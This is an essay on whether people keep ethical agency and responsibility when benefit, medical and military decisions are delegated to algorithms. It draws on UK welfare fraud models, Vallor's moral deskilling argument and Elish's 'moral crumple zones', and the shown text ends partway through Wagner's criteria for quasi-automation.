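# Human ethical agency when decisions are delegated to algorithms: judgement, education and institutional responsibility

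## What it means to delegate a decision and remain responsible for it

Ethical agency is the capacity to recognise what is morally at stake in a decision, make a reasoned judgement, act on it and answer for the decision afterwards. This is harder when software does some of the work. Banks, hospitals and welfare offices use programs that rank cases, recommend outcomes or decide cases themselves. Delegating a decision to such a program means handing over part or all of it, from asking for a recommendation that a person may reject to letting an outcome take effect without anyone checking it. The reviewer is the person who checks the output and accepts or overrides it. Organisations that delegate in this way often say that a human being remains responsible, but whether that is true depends a good deal on what that person can still see and do.

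*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as dividing up work and also assigning authority and responsibility, which entails accountability for the outcome. Authority can pass to a machine, but responsibility is harder to transfer. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) argued that computers can be decision makers even when people use them to decide, just as a president is a decision maker even though voters use the president to make decisions. Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control." But a computer that is not a person has only causal responsibility for what it does. The people who gave it the power therefore have a continuing duty to ask how competent it is, how that competence has been shown, and why it should decide in place of a person.

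### A caseworker and a risk score

A benefits office might use a model to score every new claim for the risk of fraud. A caseworker sees the high-scoring claims on her screen, with the score beside each name. She can pay, ask for more evidence or refuse.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar system. People who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment; the department provided 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, a machine-learning classifier scores the requests and refers the riskiest to an employee, who decides. Unlike the imagined caseworker, this employee sees no score, is not told that the model sent the case, and receives a control group mixed in with the risky cases. The campaign group Foxglove pressed the department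 about its fraud algorithm for three years. Its article *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports much the same arrangement and says Foxglove could not prove that the algorithm decides any claim. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes a similar trend in American states, which are spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan food-stamp applications for mistakes, under threat of federal penalties for payment errors.

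Moral judgement begins before a caseworker opens a file, because someone has to decide whom to investigate, and investigations burden people who have done nothing wrong. For advances the burden looks small, a median of one extra day's wait for those whom staff then approve. It is probably greater in DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, for which the department is now testing another model to select claims. Only 21 per cent of those reviews find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, so roughly four in five involve someone whose payments were right. The burden may also fall unevenly. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the advances model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff turned down the two groups' referred requests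 at an equivalent rate. The model also referred some age groups more often, and those referrals were less often correct. The department called the concerns minimal, kept using the model and promised to retrain it.

The data behind a decision may also omit facts that would excuse someone. Suppose a claimant reported a new job three weeks late because her son was in hospital. The data would show that the report was late, but not whether the cause was dishonesty, confusion or something any decent official would forgive. Sometimes the missing fact is simpler. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń* retells cases from The Guardian in which parents lost child benefit over travel records. One parent never took the flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in, and another had gone abroad to collect a husband's remains.

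Those parents were also affected by a decision about when to stop payment. HMRC, the British tax authority, had matched its Child Benefit records against Home Office travel data, without using a risk model. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC dropped an early check of payroll records and by October 2025 had suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants. Over 8,000 people who were entitled to the money lost it without warning. Since March 2026 HMRC has given claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending payment. The evidence on file can be the same as before, but claimants now keep receiving the money during that month, and HMRC bears the risk of overpaying.

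### Noticing, judging, acting, answering

In a job like this, a caseworker can easily do some parts of ethical agency without the others, which include noticing what is at stake, judging, acting and answering for the decision. She may never notice that a refusal on Thursday leaves a family without food money until Monday, if her screen shows only an amount and a score. She may notice but adopt the score instead of judging for herself. She may judge well but be unable to act, because releasing a flagged payment takes a supervisor's code and the supervisor is on leave. She may also have to answer for a decision because her name is on the letter, even though she did none of these things. In a footnote to *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, writing as someone who builds AI for government, argues that keeping a human accountable is a weaker demand than keeping a human deciding,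 since a person could meet it simply by agreeing to take the blame.

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) uses three conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* for when it is fair to hold an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that involves doing right or wrong, have the understanding and access to evidence needed to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives a similar list for moral agency: knowledge, control and the ability to act on reasons, plus the capacity to suffer or enjoy.

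The caseworker's choice stays morally significant under List and Pettit's test, whatever software she uses. Delegation affects the other two conditions, because it can narrow the evidence she sees and reduce what she can change without changing her job title. Some philosophers infer that nobody may be properly responsible for what an automated system does, which they call a "responsibility gap". Others think existing ways of allocating responsibility are adequate, and the encyclopedia leaves the question open.

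### Maximising an objective and questioning it

Textbooks of AI use the word "agent" more thinly. In the standard account, which Peris and Scantamburlo, in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education*, take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. For each action *a* it works out

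EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*),

the sum, over every possible outcome *s*, of the outcome's probability given the action and the evidence *e*, times the outcome's value U.

Some invented numbers for a benefits office illustrate this. Suppose a fraudulent advance loses £500, a review costs £40 of staff time, and a review always uncovers fraud. A maximiser then refers every claim whose probability of fraud *p* satisfies 500*p* > 40, or *p* above 8 per cent. If we add a harm of £60 for each honest claimant who has to wait, the condition becomes 500*p* > 40 + 60(1 − *p*), and the cut-off rises to about 18 per cent. The calculation can be done with or without that harm, so somebody had to decide that an honest person's delay counts, that £60 is the figure, and that money is a tolerable measure of it.

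An agent in the fuller sense can ask those questions. Dai calls this volitional agency, an idea that comes largely from the philosopher Charles Taylor, and contrasts it with "mechanistic" agency, which converts information into action. A volitional agent acts from its own desires and purposes. Peris and Scantamburlo trace this view back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, and borrow Taylor's distinction between weak evaluation, which is judging what works best, and strong evaluation, which is judging whether the motive and the means are worthy. A person can stop halfway, re-examine the aim and drop it. Peris and Scantamburlo compare the human to an archer and the AI system to the arrow, and they want oversight because the archer chooses the target but cannot steer every part of the flight. The machine's agency is "delegated", meaning that people set its goals and limits beforehand.

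This contrast is easily overstated, because people work to given targets too. A caseworker whose only aim is to close forty files a day is behaving much like the textbook maximiser. Peris and Scantamburlo themselves accept that a system built on a language model might reason through conflicting principles. Dai allows that AI may come to represent complex moral judgements, but doubts that this would give it the control that responsibility requires. How far such systems can question their own aims is still disputed, but the dispute doesn't affect the caseworker's situation, since a fraud classifier outputs only a probability. Only a person can question the classifier's objective, and that person needs some way of seeing what it is.

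### Degrees of delegation

Lawyers often use two categories. Counsel, a British legal magazine, separates automated decisions with human input from those without. Four degrees of delegation are more useful for seeing what is left for a person to decide.

| Degree | What the machine does with a claim | What is left to the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a score or a mismatch in the records | She chooses what to ask, what weight to give the signal and what to decide |
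| Recommends | Proposes "pay" or "refuse" | She accepts or rejects the proposal, and needs reasons of her own to reject it |
| Decides unless stopped | Suspends payment on Friday unless she objects | She has a veto, if she has the time and information to use it |
| Decides alone | Suspends payment and sends the letter | She handles complaints and appeals after the harm; someone may be able to switch the system off |

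When a machine only informs, its output is a reason to look further. DWP takes this view of a newer scheme in which banks flag accounts that may break the benefit rules, stating in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing." Time matters most at the third degree of delegation. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, describes a military example in which software compresses the steps from finding a target to striking it into minutes or seconds, leaving little room for a human check.

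Engineers have drawn up such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for operating undersea equipment remotely. A more recent one, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sorts AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) by the role left to the user:

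- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and can take over at any moment.
- A consultant gives feedback but may have no direct way to take over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lapse into rubber-stamping. They also argue that the degree of delegation is a design decision, separate from the system's capability, because designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. So whoever sets the degree of delegation has made a choice and can answer for it.

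The stated degree of delegation can be misleading, though. DWP states that its model makes no automated decisions and that a human always decides. Yet the model refers requests in real time, some other requests go through automatically, and a referral delays an honest claimant by a day. Choosing whom to investigate is itself a decision, and the model makes it. Moor distinguishes a narrow sense of "making a decision", which covers only the final selection, from a broad sense, which also includes finding and weighing the options. The caseworker still makes the decision in the narrow sense but shares it with the model in the broad sense.

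*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from economics, drawn by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that determines which options managers see can acquire real authority even though the managers still sign off on decisions. benjosaur's example is software that sorts the public's replies to a government consultation into themes. Officials still choose the policy, but an earlier, partly moral judgement has shaped their picture of the replies. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, someone who used to look for suspicious claims now checks the claims a machine has flagged.

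### What can go wrong for the reviewer

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that is usually reliable, so that its failures go unnoticed. For example, after a year of sensible scores, the caseworker stops opening the attachments. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount contrary information, as when she follows an unfavourable score even though the payslip supports the claimant. She makes a commission error if she refuses an honest claimant on wrong advice, and an omission error if she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a forged tenancy agreement in a low-scoring claim. Overreliance is the general term for accepting machine output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better.

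Deskilling is slower. People lose a skill when a machine takes over the occasions for practising it, and in moral deskilling they lose moral perception and judgement in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues use an older term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that people carry out without moral scrutiny once they accept an authority. They are concerned with AI agents that pass orders down a chain, but a caseworker with a long queue can also have such a zone.

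DWP's practice of hiding the score looks like a sensible guard against automation bias, since nobody can defer to a number they can't see. It also protects the statistics. The department counts a referral as correct when a human refuses payment, and the model learns from past outcomes, so reviewers who simply followed the flag would make a bad model look good and then help to train the next one. But a caseworker who doesn't know a model is involved can't notice that it keeps sending her the wrong people, so that task falls to whoever reads the fairness statistics.

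There are four views on how people can keep their ethical agency under these arrangements. The first is that people keep moral judgement only by exercising it, so delegation weakens it. The second places responsibility chiefly on the institutions that buy, configure and staff the systems. The third accepts delegation wherever the machine serves human ends better, while the fourth reserves some decisions for people however well the machine performs. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is factual and depends on whether reviewers catch the machine's errors, whether reliance erodes skill and the sense of responsibility, whether training, incentives or better design keep people attentive, and whether anyone can teach professionals and citizens to use these systems responsibly. DWP calls the human decision its "ultimate safeguard". If reviewers turn out to miss most errors,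 that safeguard is weaker than the phrase suggests, and the case for institutional responsibility is stronger. If people retain moral judgement without practice, the first view is much less convincing.

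## The view that moral judgement must be practised

Aristotle held that people become good in roughly the way they become good builders or musicians, by practising. The philosopher Daniel Russell (2023) stresses that this is a mundane idea, since acquiring a virtue is one more case of getting better at something through training. If that is right, people who seldom make moral decisions will get worse at them or never become good at them. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, developed this into an argument about automation, first about soldiers and later about everyone.

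### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, starts from practical wisdom, the ability, learned through experience, to judge what a particular situation calls for. An honest person wants to tell the truth, but she has also learned whom to tell, when, and how much. The argument then goes like this:

1. Practical wisdom depends on moral skills, meaning practical knowledge of how to act well. Having the skills isn't enough for virtue, since someone may use them unreliably or only for gain, but nobody can be virtuous without them.
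2. People acquire moral skills through repeated practice. At first they follow someone who already has the skills, and they need chances to make mistakes and be corrected.
3. When a machine takes over a decision, people lose occasions for that practice.
4. Unless they find the practice somewhere else, their moral skills may decay, and newcomers may never acquire them.

Vallor argues that supervising a machine gives people poor practice in making decisions themselves, and this is probably the part of the argument that matters most for reviewers. Someone who deserves the authority to override a decision must be expert in making decisions of the same or a similar kind, and people get that expertise by making them. An operator who has a fraction of a second to veto a strike, or who watches dozens of drones at once, can't investigate or reflect. The first supervisors may still do well because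 they learned the job before it was automated, but their successors won't have that advantage.

Losing a skill is a different problem from never learning it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves "deskilling" for the loss of a skill that someone already had, and describes it as the sum of many delegations, each of which may have been reasonable. This loss is fairly easy to detect because earlier assessments showed competence, whereas a trainee who never had the skill has no such record. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in many fields people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and that organisations are likely to hand those tasks to AI agents first. A benefits office could therefore keep excellent senior caseworkers for years while losing its means of training new ones.

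Vallor takes the terms "deskilling", "reskilling" and "upskilling" from the sociology of work. Deskilling is the kind of loss described in Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the standard reference for how automated machine tools devalued machinists' skills. Reskilling means learning different skills, and upskilling means moving to more demanding ones. Vallor recounts that sociologists came to use the idea of deskilling less, largely because computers seemed to upskill as many workers as they deskilled, freeing clerks from filing and copying for work that required more knowledge.

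Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, argues that technology can strengthen moral skills as well as erode them, depending on how people use it, and calls the future of character "ambiguous". Software could give soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or feedback on how well their past decisions matched the standards of their profession. Vallor is pessimistic because market and cultural forces don't currently favour such uses. Vallor (2017), in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, adds that past automation eventually opened new fields for human expertise, but that this may not happen again if machine expertise, or something that passes for it, is a more convenient substitute.

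*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes a practical worry about losing skills from a deeper one. People lose a skill only once they no longer need to use it regularly, so the practical worry is mainly about what happens if the technology fails. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan from the Australian National University, adds another practical concern. Moral norms change, while systems trained on past data reproduce past values, so somebody has to remain able to revise them.

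The deeper worry is that people who stop exercising judgement lose part of a good life. Vallor compares moral skill with the ability to make beautiful things by hand, which people would regret losing even if machines made equally good ones. In a benefits office the practical worry seems much stronger. A claimant whom the office has wrongly refused has little reason to care what the refusal did to the caseworker's character, but she may well care whether anybody thought about her case. The Australian plan suggests that deliberating skilfully about decisions that seriously affect other people may be part of treating them with respect.

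### From soldiers to everyone

Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, extends the thesis to society at large in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* (2019). He sees moral deskilling as a small part of a very long trend towards specialisation. People first handed skills to other people and then to machines, which made societies more efficient but also more fragile. If very few people can still make a certain kind of decision, hardly anyone can tell when an AI system is making it badly.

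Green lists six ways in which AI could lower moral capacities: misinformation and poor education, distraction, technology that treats adults like children, lack of moral experience, ordinary complexity that nobody can follow, and complexity created to deceive. This thesis is broader and looser than Vallor's. Lack of moral experience is clearly deskilling, and infantilisation probably is too, but a person who acts badly on false information may still have good judgement. Green pairs each threat with a remedy, such as software that filters out distractions and highlights ethical issues, provided it doesn't make the decision.

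Green's main analogy is with airline pilots, who leave the cruise to the autopilot and handle takeoff and landing, which require the most skill, themselves. Most people can likewise run much of morality on autopilot, since not stealing is easy for them, and save their effort for hard cases. The analogy has two problems. Pilots have crashed after automation failed during the cruise and they suddenly had to take control, as on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. And while a pilot always knows when the landing is coming, a caseworker can't tell a hard claim from an easy one until she has read it.

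The Air France example appears in a footnote to a book of which Green is a lead author, the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture's *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The group consists of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists whom a Vatican office brought together. They deny that deskilling is bad in itself, since hardly anyone regrets the loss of flint knapping, and they doubt that any general rule separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Instead they propose three levels of caution:

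- Low caution for simple, repetitive tasks that are remote from the purpose of the work, such as tightening a bolt on an assembly line.
- High caution for technical tasks that are closer to the purpose and leave room to improve. Their example is mental arithmetic, which they think people should keep practising although calculators exist.
- No complete outsourcing of tasks that give great scope to judgement, empathy and practical wisdom. Here, they write, deskilling becomes "de-virtuing", and the only open question is how people take part.

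In a benefits office, matching names across two databases would fall at the first level, working out an irregular income at the second, and deciding whether a claimant has a good excuse at the third. But these often come as one task. A caseworker may discover the excuse while working out the income, for example when a claimant has no wages for a fortnight because they were at a hospital bedside.

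The group also distinguishes absolute deskilling, a fall against a fixed standard, from relative deskilling, in which people keep their skill but the work becomes more complex. This complicates the case against delegation. If benefit rules multiply every year, caseworkers may become less and less able to do the job even in an office that refuses all software.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

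Each part of ethical agency requires certain capacities of a reviewer. Noticing requires moral attention. Judging requires knowledge of the domain, an understanding of how the system fails, and awareness of one's own uncertainty. Answering for a decision requires the ability to give reasons, and acting sometimes requires a willingness to dissent.

Suppose our caseworker opens a claim from a man who says he lives alone. The software recommends refusal, because eleven other people claim from his address and the model treats shared addresses as a sign of fraud. The man mentions in a free-text note that he has sold his phone.

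Moral attention makes her stop at the phone, because the usual next step is a telephone interview and claimants who miss it lose their claims. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that directing attention well is a moral skill, with standards of success that guide practice. They assess it by what a person attends to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. Someone who watches a drowning child only because she fears a lawsuit attends to the right thing for a poor reason.

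They write about the software that selects what people see online, and they think it could deskill users even if it always directed their attention to the right things. A benefits office might add an alert for vulnerable claimants. A caseworker who looked for hardship only when the alert appeared would overlook this man if selling a phone didn't trigger it.

She can tell from her domain knowledge that the address is a hostel, and that unrelated people who share a hostel are not a household. Vallor says a supervisor must already have this expertise.

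She also needs to understand how the system fails. If she has seen it flag hostel residents before, she knows how little this flag means. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) consider systems in which neither users nor developers can trace how inputs lead to outputs. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can't inspect the animal's mind but learns the cues that show what it is about to do. "Getting to know" a system means learning when it is close to the limits of what it can do well. That requires exposure to its errors, which DWP's reviewers don't get because nobody tells them which cases the model sent.

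Suppose she is sure about the hostel but not about whether the man's immigration papers entitle him to the benefit. Because she knows she is unsure, she asks a colleague. If she had not noticed her uncertainty, she might have let the score decide, although it has nothing to do with immigration papers.

Then she has to give reasons. A supervisor or a tribunal can check a reason like "the other eleven claimants are unrelated hostel residents", but not "the score looked wrong". In *Virtue as a Skill*, Julia Annas links the ancient comparison of virtue with skill to a demand that moral agents be able to reflect on what they do, find the principles behind it and justify it when necessary. *Knowing more than we can tell* replies that people's ability to put this understanding into words has important limits. That seems true of friendship and family life. A hunch is also a good reason for an official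 to ask another question, but she owes people more than a hunch when she stops their income.

Finally, she has to pay against the recommendation, and perhaps report the hostel problem to whoever maintains the model, even if each override brings a query from her supervisor. Wood and Rebera list "epistemic courage" among the virtues that users need. She may have the skill to see exactly what is wrong but lack the virtue to act on it, and click "refuse". Stichter, in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, thinks philosophers exaggerate this contrast between skill and virtue, because psychological research shows that people also need motivation to gain and keep ordinary expertise. If so, an office that ignores every objection may eventually damage her skill as well as her willingness to use it.

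### Could people learn this by reflection?

The second step of Vallor's argument can be challenged. Perhaps people can learn to judge well by reading, arguing and thinking, in which case they would lose little by delegating decisions. Humanising Machine Intelligence takes this objection seriously but expects to reject it, on the ground that moral judgement requires sensitivity to morally relevant facts and people are unlikely to have that sensitivity without experience. For example, someone who has read the rulebook knows that hardship counts but may not recognise a sold phone as a sign of hardship.

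Vallor also thinks that textbooks can't produce the skill, and doubts that war games and simulators have enough "moral gravity" to do so. The claim about simulators is weaker, because Vallor offers no evidence for it and how well a teaching method works has to be settled by evidence on education. The practice view also includes reflection, which corrects what practice has taught. According to Annas (2023), people first learn virtues from their culture by practising them, and later become able to ask whether those virtues aim at anything good or are merely conventional.

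Wood and Rebera go further and hold that good judgement consists mostly of seeing a situation rightly, which no set of rules can capture. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, while a human who saw that he was bathing might hesitate. They infer that machines can't have this ability, since if anyone could codify it, someone probably would have built it into the system. This inference is weak because the opaque systems they discuss learned much of what they do from examples, without anyone writing the rules down, which is also roughly how people acquire tacit skill. Their separate claim, that a machine can take over a person's function but not the responsibility, doesn't depend on this inference.

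A more serious difficulty is getting feedback. A bicycle mechanic knows she has failed when the chain slips, but it isn't obvious how someone finds out that a moral judgement was wrong. In *The Skill Model: A Dilemma for Virtue Ethics* (2023), Schuster argues that skill is a useful model for virtue only if there are standards independent of the person judging. Schuster and Lazar think these standards are usually clear enough in daily life, where a child who stares at someone in a wheelchair gets instructions and irritated looks.

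Caseworkers get much less feedback. If a caseworker pays a claimant who forged documents, the fraud may be discovered months later, possibly by someone else. If she refuses an honest claimant who then gives up, she may never learn of her mistake. After ten years, she could be quick and confident but no better at judging claims. Practice preserves judgement only where people find out how their decisions turned out, so the view supports keeping human decisions only in offices that give staff this information, which many may not do.

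### Is it one skill or many?

Vallor's thesis has a narrow version and a wide one. In the narrow version, caseworkers who stop judging claims lose the ability to judge them. The wide version holds that people who hand over enough decisions become worse people. The two versions depend on different assumptions about moral skill.

Shepherd argues in *Practical structure and moral skill* that humans have no general capacity for moral excellence. They can have moral skill in a limited area, but even that is prone to misfire. If Shepherd is right, the wide version is less plausible, because a caseworker who defers to a fraud score all day can still be as perceptive a friend as ever. But the narrow version is more plausible, because being a perceptive friend won't maintain her judgement about claims. If moral skill is general, delegation at work could damage her judgement elsewhere, but the rest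 of her life would also provide plenty of practice.

Moral judgement probably transfers only in part from one job to another. Willingness to dissent looks transferable, but knowledge of how a particular model treats hostels clearly isn't. Vallor's point about supervisors depends only on the skills specific to a job, which is one reason to find it more convincing than the broader warnings about human character.

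Humanising Machine Intelligence proposed an experiment in which participants would make the moral decisions in a task themselves, share them with a machine or leave them to it, and would then have an opportunity to cheat at something else. More cheating after automation would show that the effect of automation spreads between tasks. It would not show deskilling, because nobody loses a skill in half an hour. A more natural explanation would be that the participants had stopped feeling responsible.

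### Do routine cases get in the way or train people?

Delegation might improve judgement if it removed the tedious cases. Green hopes AI could solve the easier problems and leave people to concentrate on the biggest ones, such as hunger and peace. Similarly, in the Australian plan, robots that shop and cook make time for more involved parenting.

The main objection to leaving simple cases to a machine is that people learn to handle unusual cases by handling simple ones, so the machine may remove the training they need for the cases on which it fails. Engineering researchers call this one of the "ironies of automation". A caseworker learns to notice an odd tenancy agreement by reading many ordinary ones, and a colleague who has seen only suspicious agreements has nothing to compare them with. The time saved helps someone who already has the skill, at least for a while, but helps a trainee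 much less.

Wood and Rebera offer a rule for deciding when to delegate. They treat judgement as a finite resource that runs down with fatigue and overload and recovers with rest. A commander should use an opaque system only if she would otherwise expect to run out of judgement before making all the decisions that need it, and only after considering simpler systems and other people. If the enemy opens a second front, for instance, she might let a system intercept incoming missiles while she keeps the other targeting decisions. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of judgement that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who has delegated should end the day close to 0, and if she has plenty left, she delegated too early.

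This rule directly answers the deskilling worry, because a person who follows it always practises as much as she can. But there is no such meter, and a tired person is a poor judge of how tired she is. Ending each day near zero also leaves her nothing for a late emergency. Wood and Rebera concede that one narrow task might always be the first to go, so that people lose that skill entirely, and they know of no sure way to prevent this. The rule also suits commanders better than caseworkers, who don't choose whether their department runs a model. It does give caseworkers grounds to say that forty files a day is too many to judge properly.

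Offices have other ways to keep people in practice. Humanising Machine Intelligence suggests that systems should pass a random sample of decisions to humans, and Tomašev and colleagues propose that software track what junior staff can do and send them slightly harder tasks. An office with 20 caseworkers and 2,000 claims a week could set aside 5 per cent of the claims, so that each caseworker would decide five a week without advice. Nobody knows whether five is enough. Random selection would at least include ordinary cases as well as suspicious ones, and DWP's control group may already provide some of this practice by accident.

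### What would count against the view

Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question, so it should be possible to design a study that could refute the hypothesis. One group of caseworkers could work with recommendations for several years while a similar group works without them. Researchers would then switch the software off and give both groups new claims in which the important fact is in material the model did not process, such as the note about the phone. They would record who notices the fact, what each caseworker decides and what reasons she gives.

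If the group that had recommendations did just as well, that would be strong evidence against the claim that moral skill decays in this kind of work. If people who joined after the software arrived also did as well, the claim that newcomers fail to learn would also be doubtful. If trainees who had only read and discussed cases matched those who had decided real ones, the second step of the argument would be wrong. The idea that exercising judgement is good in itself is a claim about value, so no result could refute it.

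Nobody appears to have run such a study. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. Studies that measure technical skill are more common but bear on moral judgement only indirectly.

Researchers can at least observe the delegation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes signs that chatbot users are outsourcing moral judgement, such as repeatedly asking whether they were in the wrong, treating the answer as authoritative, or being unable to proceed without it. Someone who shows these signs may have lost confidence in her judgement or may never have had much, and only a comparison over time could show which.

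Another possible result is that caseworkers' judgement declines just as much in offices that have no AI but make staff follow rigid checklists. Vallor allows for this, noting that decision trees and legalistic templates can also replace moral reasoning. This result would suggest that the cause lies in how organisations arrange work. Hovd (2023) takes a similar position in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticising Vallor for looking at individuals' traits when technology mainly changes what institutions can do.

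## The view that responsibility belongs to institutions

Suppose the caseworker with the hostel claim notices the sold phone, recognises the address and knows why the model flagged it. Whether the man gets his money still depends on her employer. She needs enough time, and forty files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day leave her about 11 minutes for each, including letters. She also needs access to the free-text note, the authority to release the payment, and some assurance that her managers won't hold her overrides against her at the next appraisal. If the office withholds any of these, her good judgement may not help the claimant.

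People who hold the institutional view conclude that responsibility lies mainly with the officials who set those conditions by buying the system, choosing what it displays, deciding how many staff to employ and writing the targets. They can still accept that virtue matters. Vallor's own example of moral skill in war is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd suggests that Thompson's upbringing and military experience both prepared him for that moment. But Thompson also had a helicopter and a crew, and a rifleman on the ground with the same character could probably have done much less.

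### Virtues that depend on the organisation

Hovd starts by rejecting an assumption he finds in Vallor, that military virtue is distinct from ordinary virtue and that people acquire it only in war. If that were true, civilians would have no standing to judge an army, and most soldiers would see too little combat to acquire military virtue. He thinks a decent person brings ordinary courage and honesty to a new job and has to learn how to apply them there.

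Hovd argues that military virtues are distinctive because they serve a common good that nobody can bring about alone, a country's safety, and he extends the point to other professions. To act well in such a role, a person has to fit her decisions into a collective effort, so her virtue consists partly of the organisation's rules, roles and tools. He borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. A change in the organisation can therefore make someone less skilled even if she herself does not change. For example, when the American basketball league reinstated a style of defence in 2001 to offset Shaquille O'Neal's physical dominance, his physique became less of an advantage.

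He argues that technology can do this by changing the scale on which an institution acts. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out more of them. A government lawyer defended the strikes by comparing them with earlier air strikes on enemy leaders. Hovd objects that this comparison leaves out the harm to civilians of living with armed aircraft loitering overhead. Even an operator of good character may not see that harm if she considers one strike at a time.

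The same could happen in a benefits office. A caseworker who opens a few mistaken reviews a year may hear about each one. But when software opens thousands of them, she still sees only one file at a time, and neither she nor her colleagues see the total.

"Deskilling" is a slightly odd word for this, since nobody has lost an ability. The staff might do well if researchers tested them with the software switched off. Claimants would still have suffered from a failure of judgement, so a study of individual skill could miss the problem. Hovd is less convincing when he says that it is largely unproblematic for ethical knowledge to move from professionals into rules and designs, because rules go out of date and somebody has to notice when they do. He holds the organisation's leaders responsible for the collective action, and thinks they are more likely than ordinary operators to be ethically deskilled.

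### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the title term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control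 room, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and cut corners on valve tests.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 is similar. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that they could have recovered. Airbus knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane. American headlines were about the pilots. Elish adds that, under the official certification standard, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed if the handover goes wrong.

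In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's system was in control. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. She bore some of the blame, since police said she had been streaming a television show, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

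Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that when the story broke, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technicians couldn't have seen the malfunction. So crumple zones seem most likely where an accident is sudden and public and the operator could in theory have prevented it. A few famous accidents can't show how common crumple zones are. In a benefits office there is rarely a single accident to report, and the blame may fall on the person who signed the letter.

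### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

Ben Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process "quasi-automated" if a human does little more than rubber-stamp a machine's decision. Border police who receive an algorithm's tip about a passenger are formally free to ignore it. Wagner argues that in practice they search the passenger, partly because their forces use the searches to calibrate the system. He adds that the police, not the software's developers, are personally liable for mistakes. He cites a figure from the EU's border agency that a guard has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller.

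He offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Applied to a caseworker, they are:

- **Time.** The less she has for each claim, the likelier it is that the machine decides.
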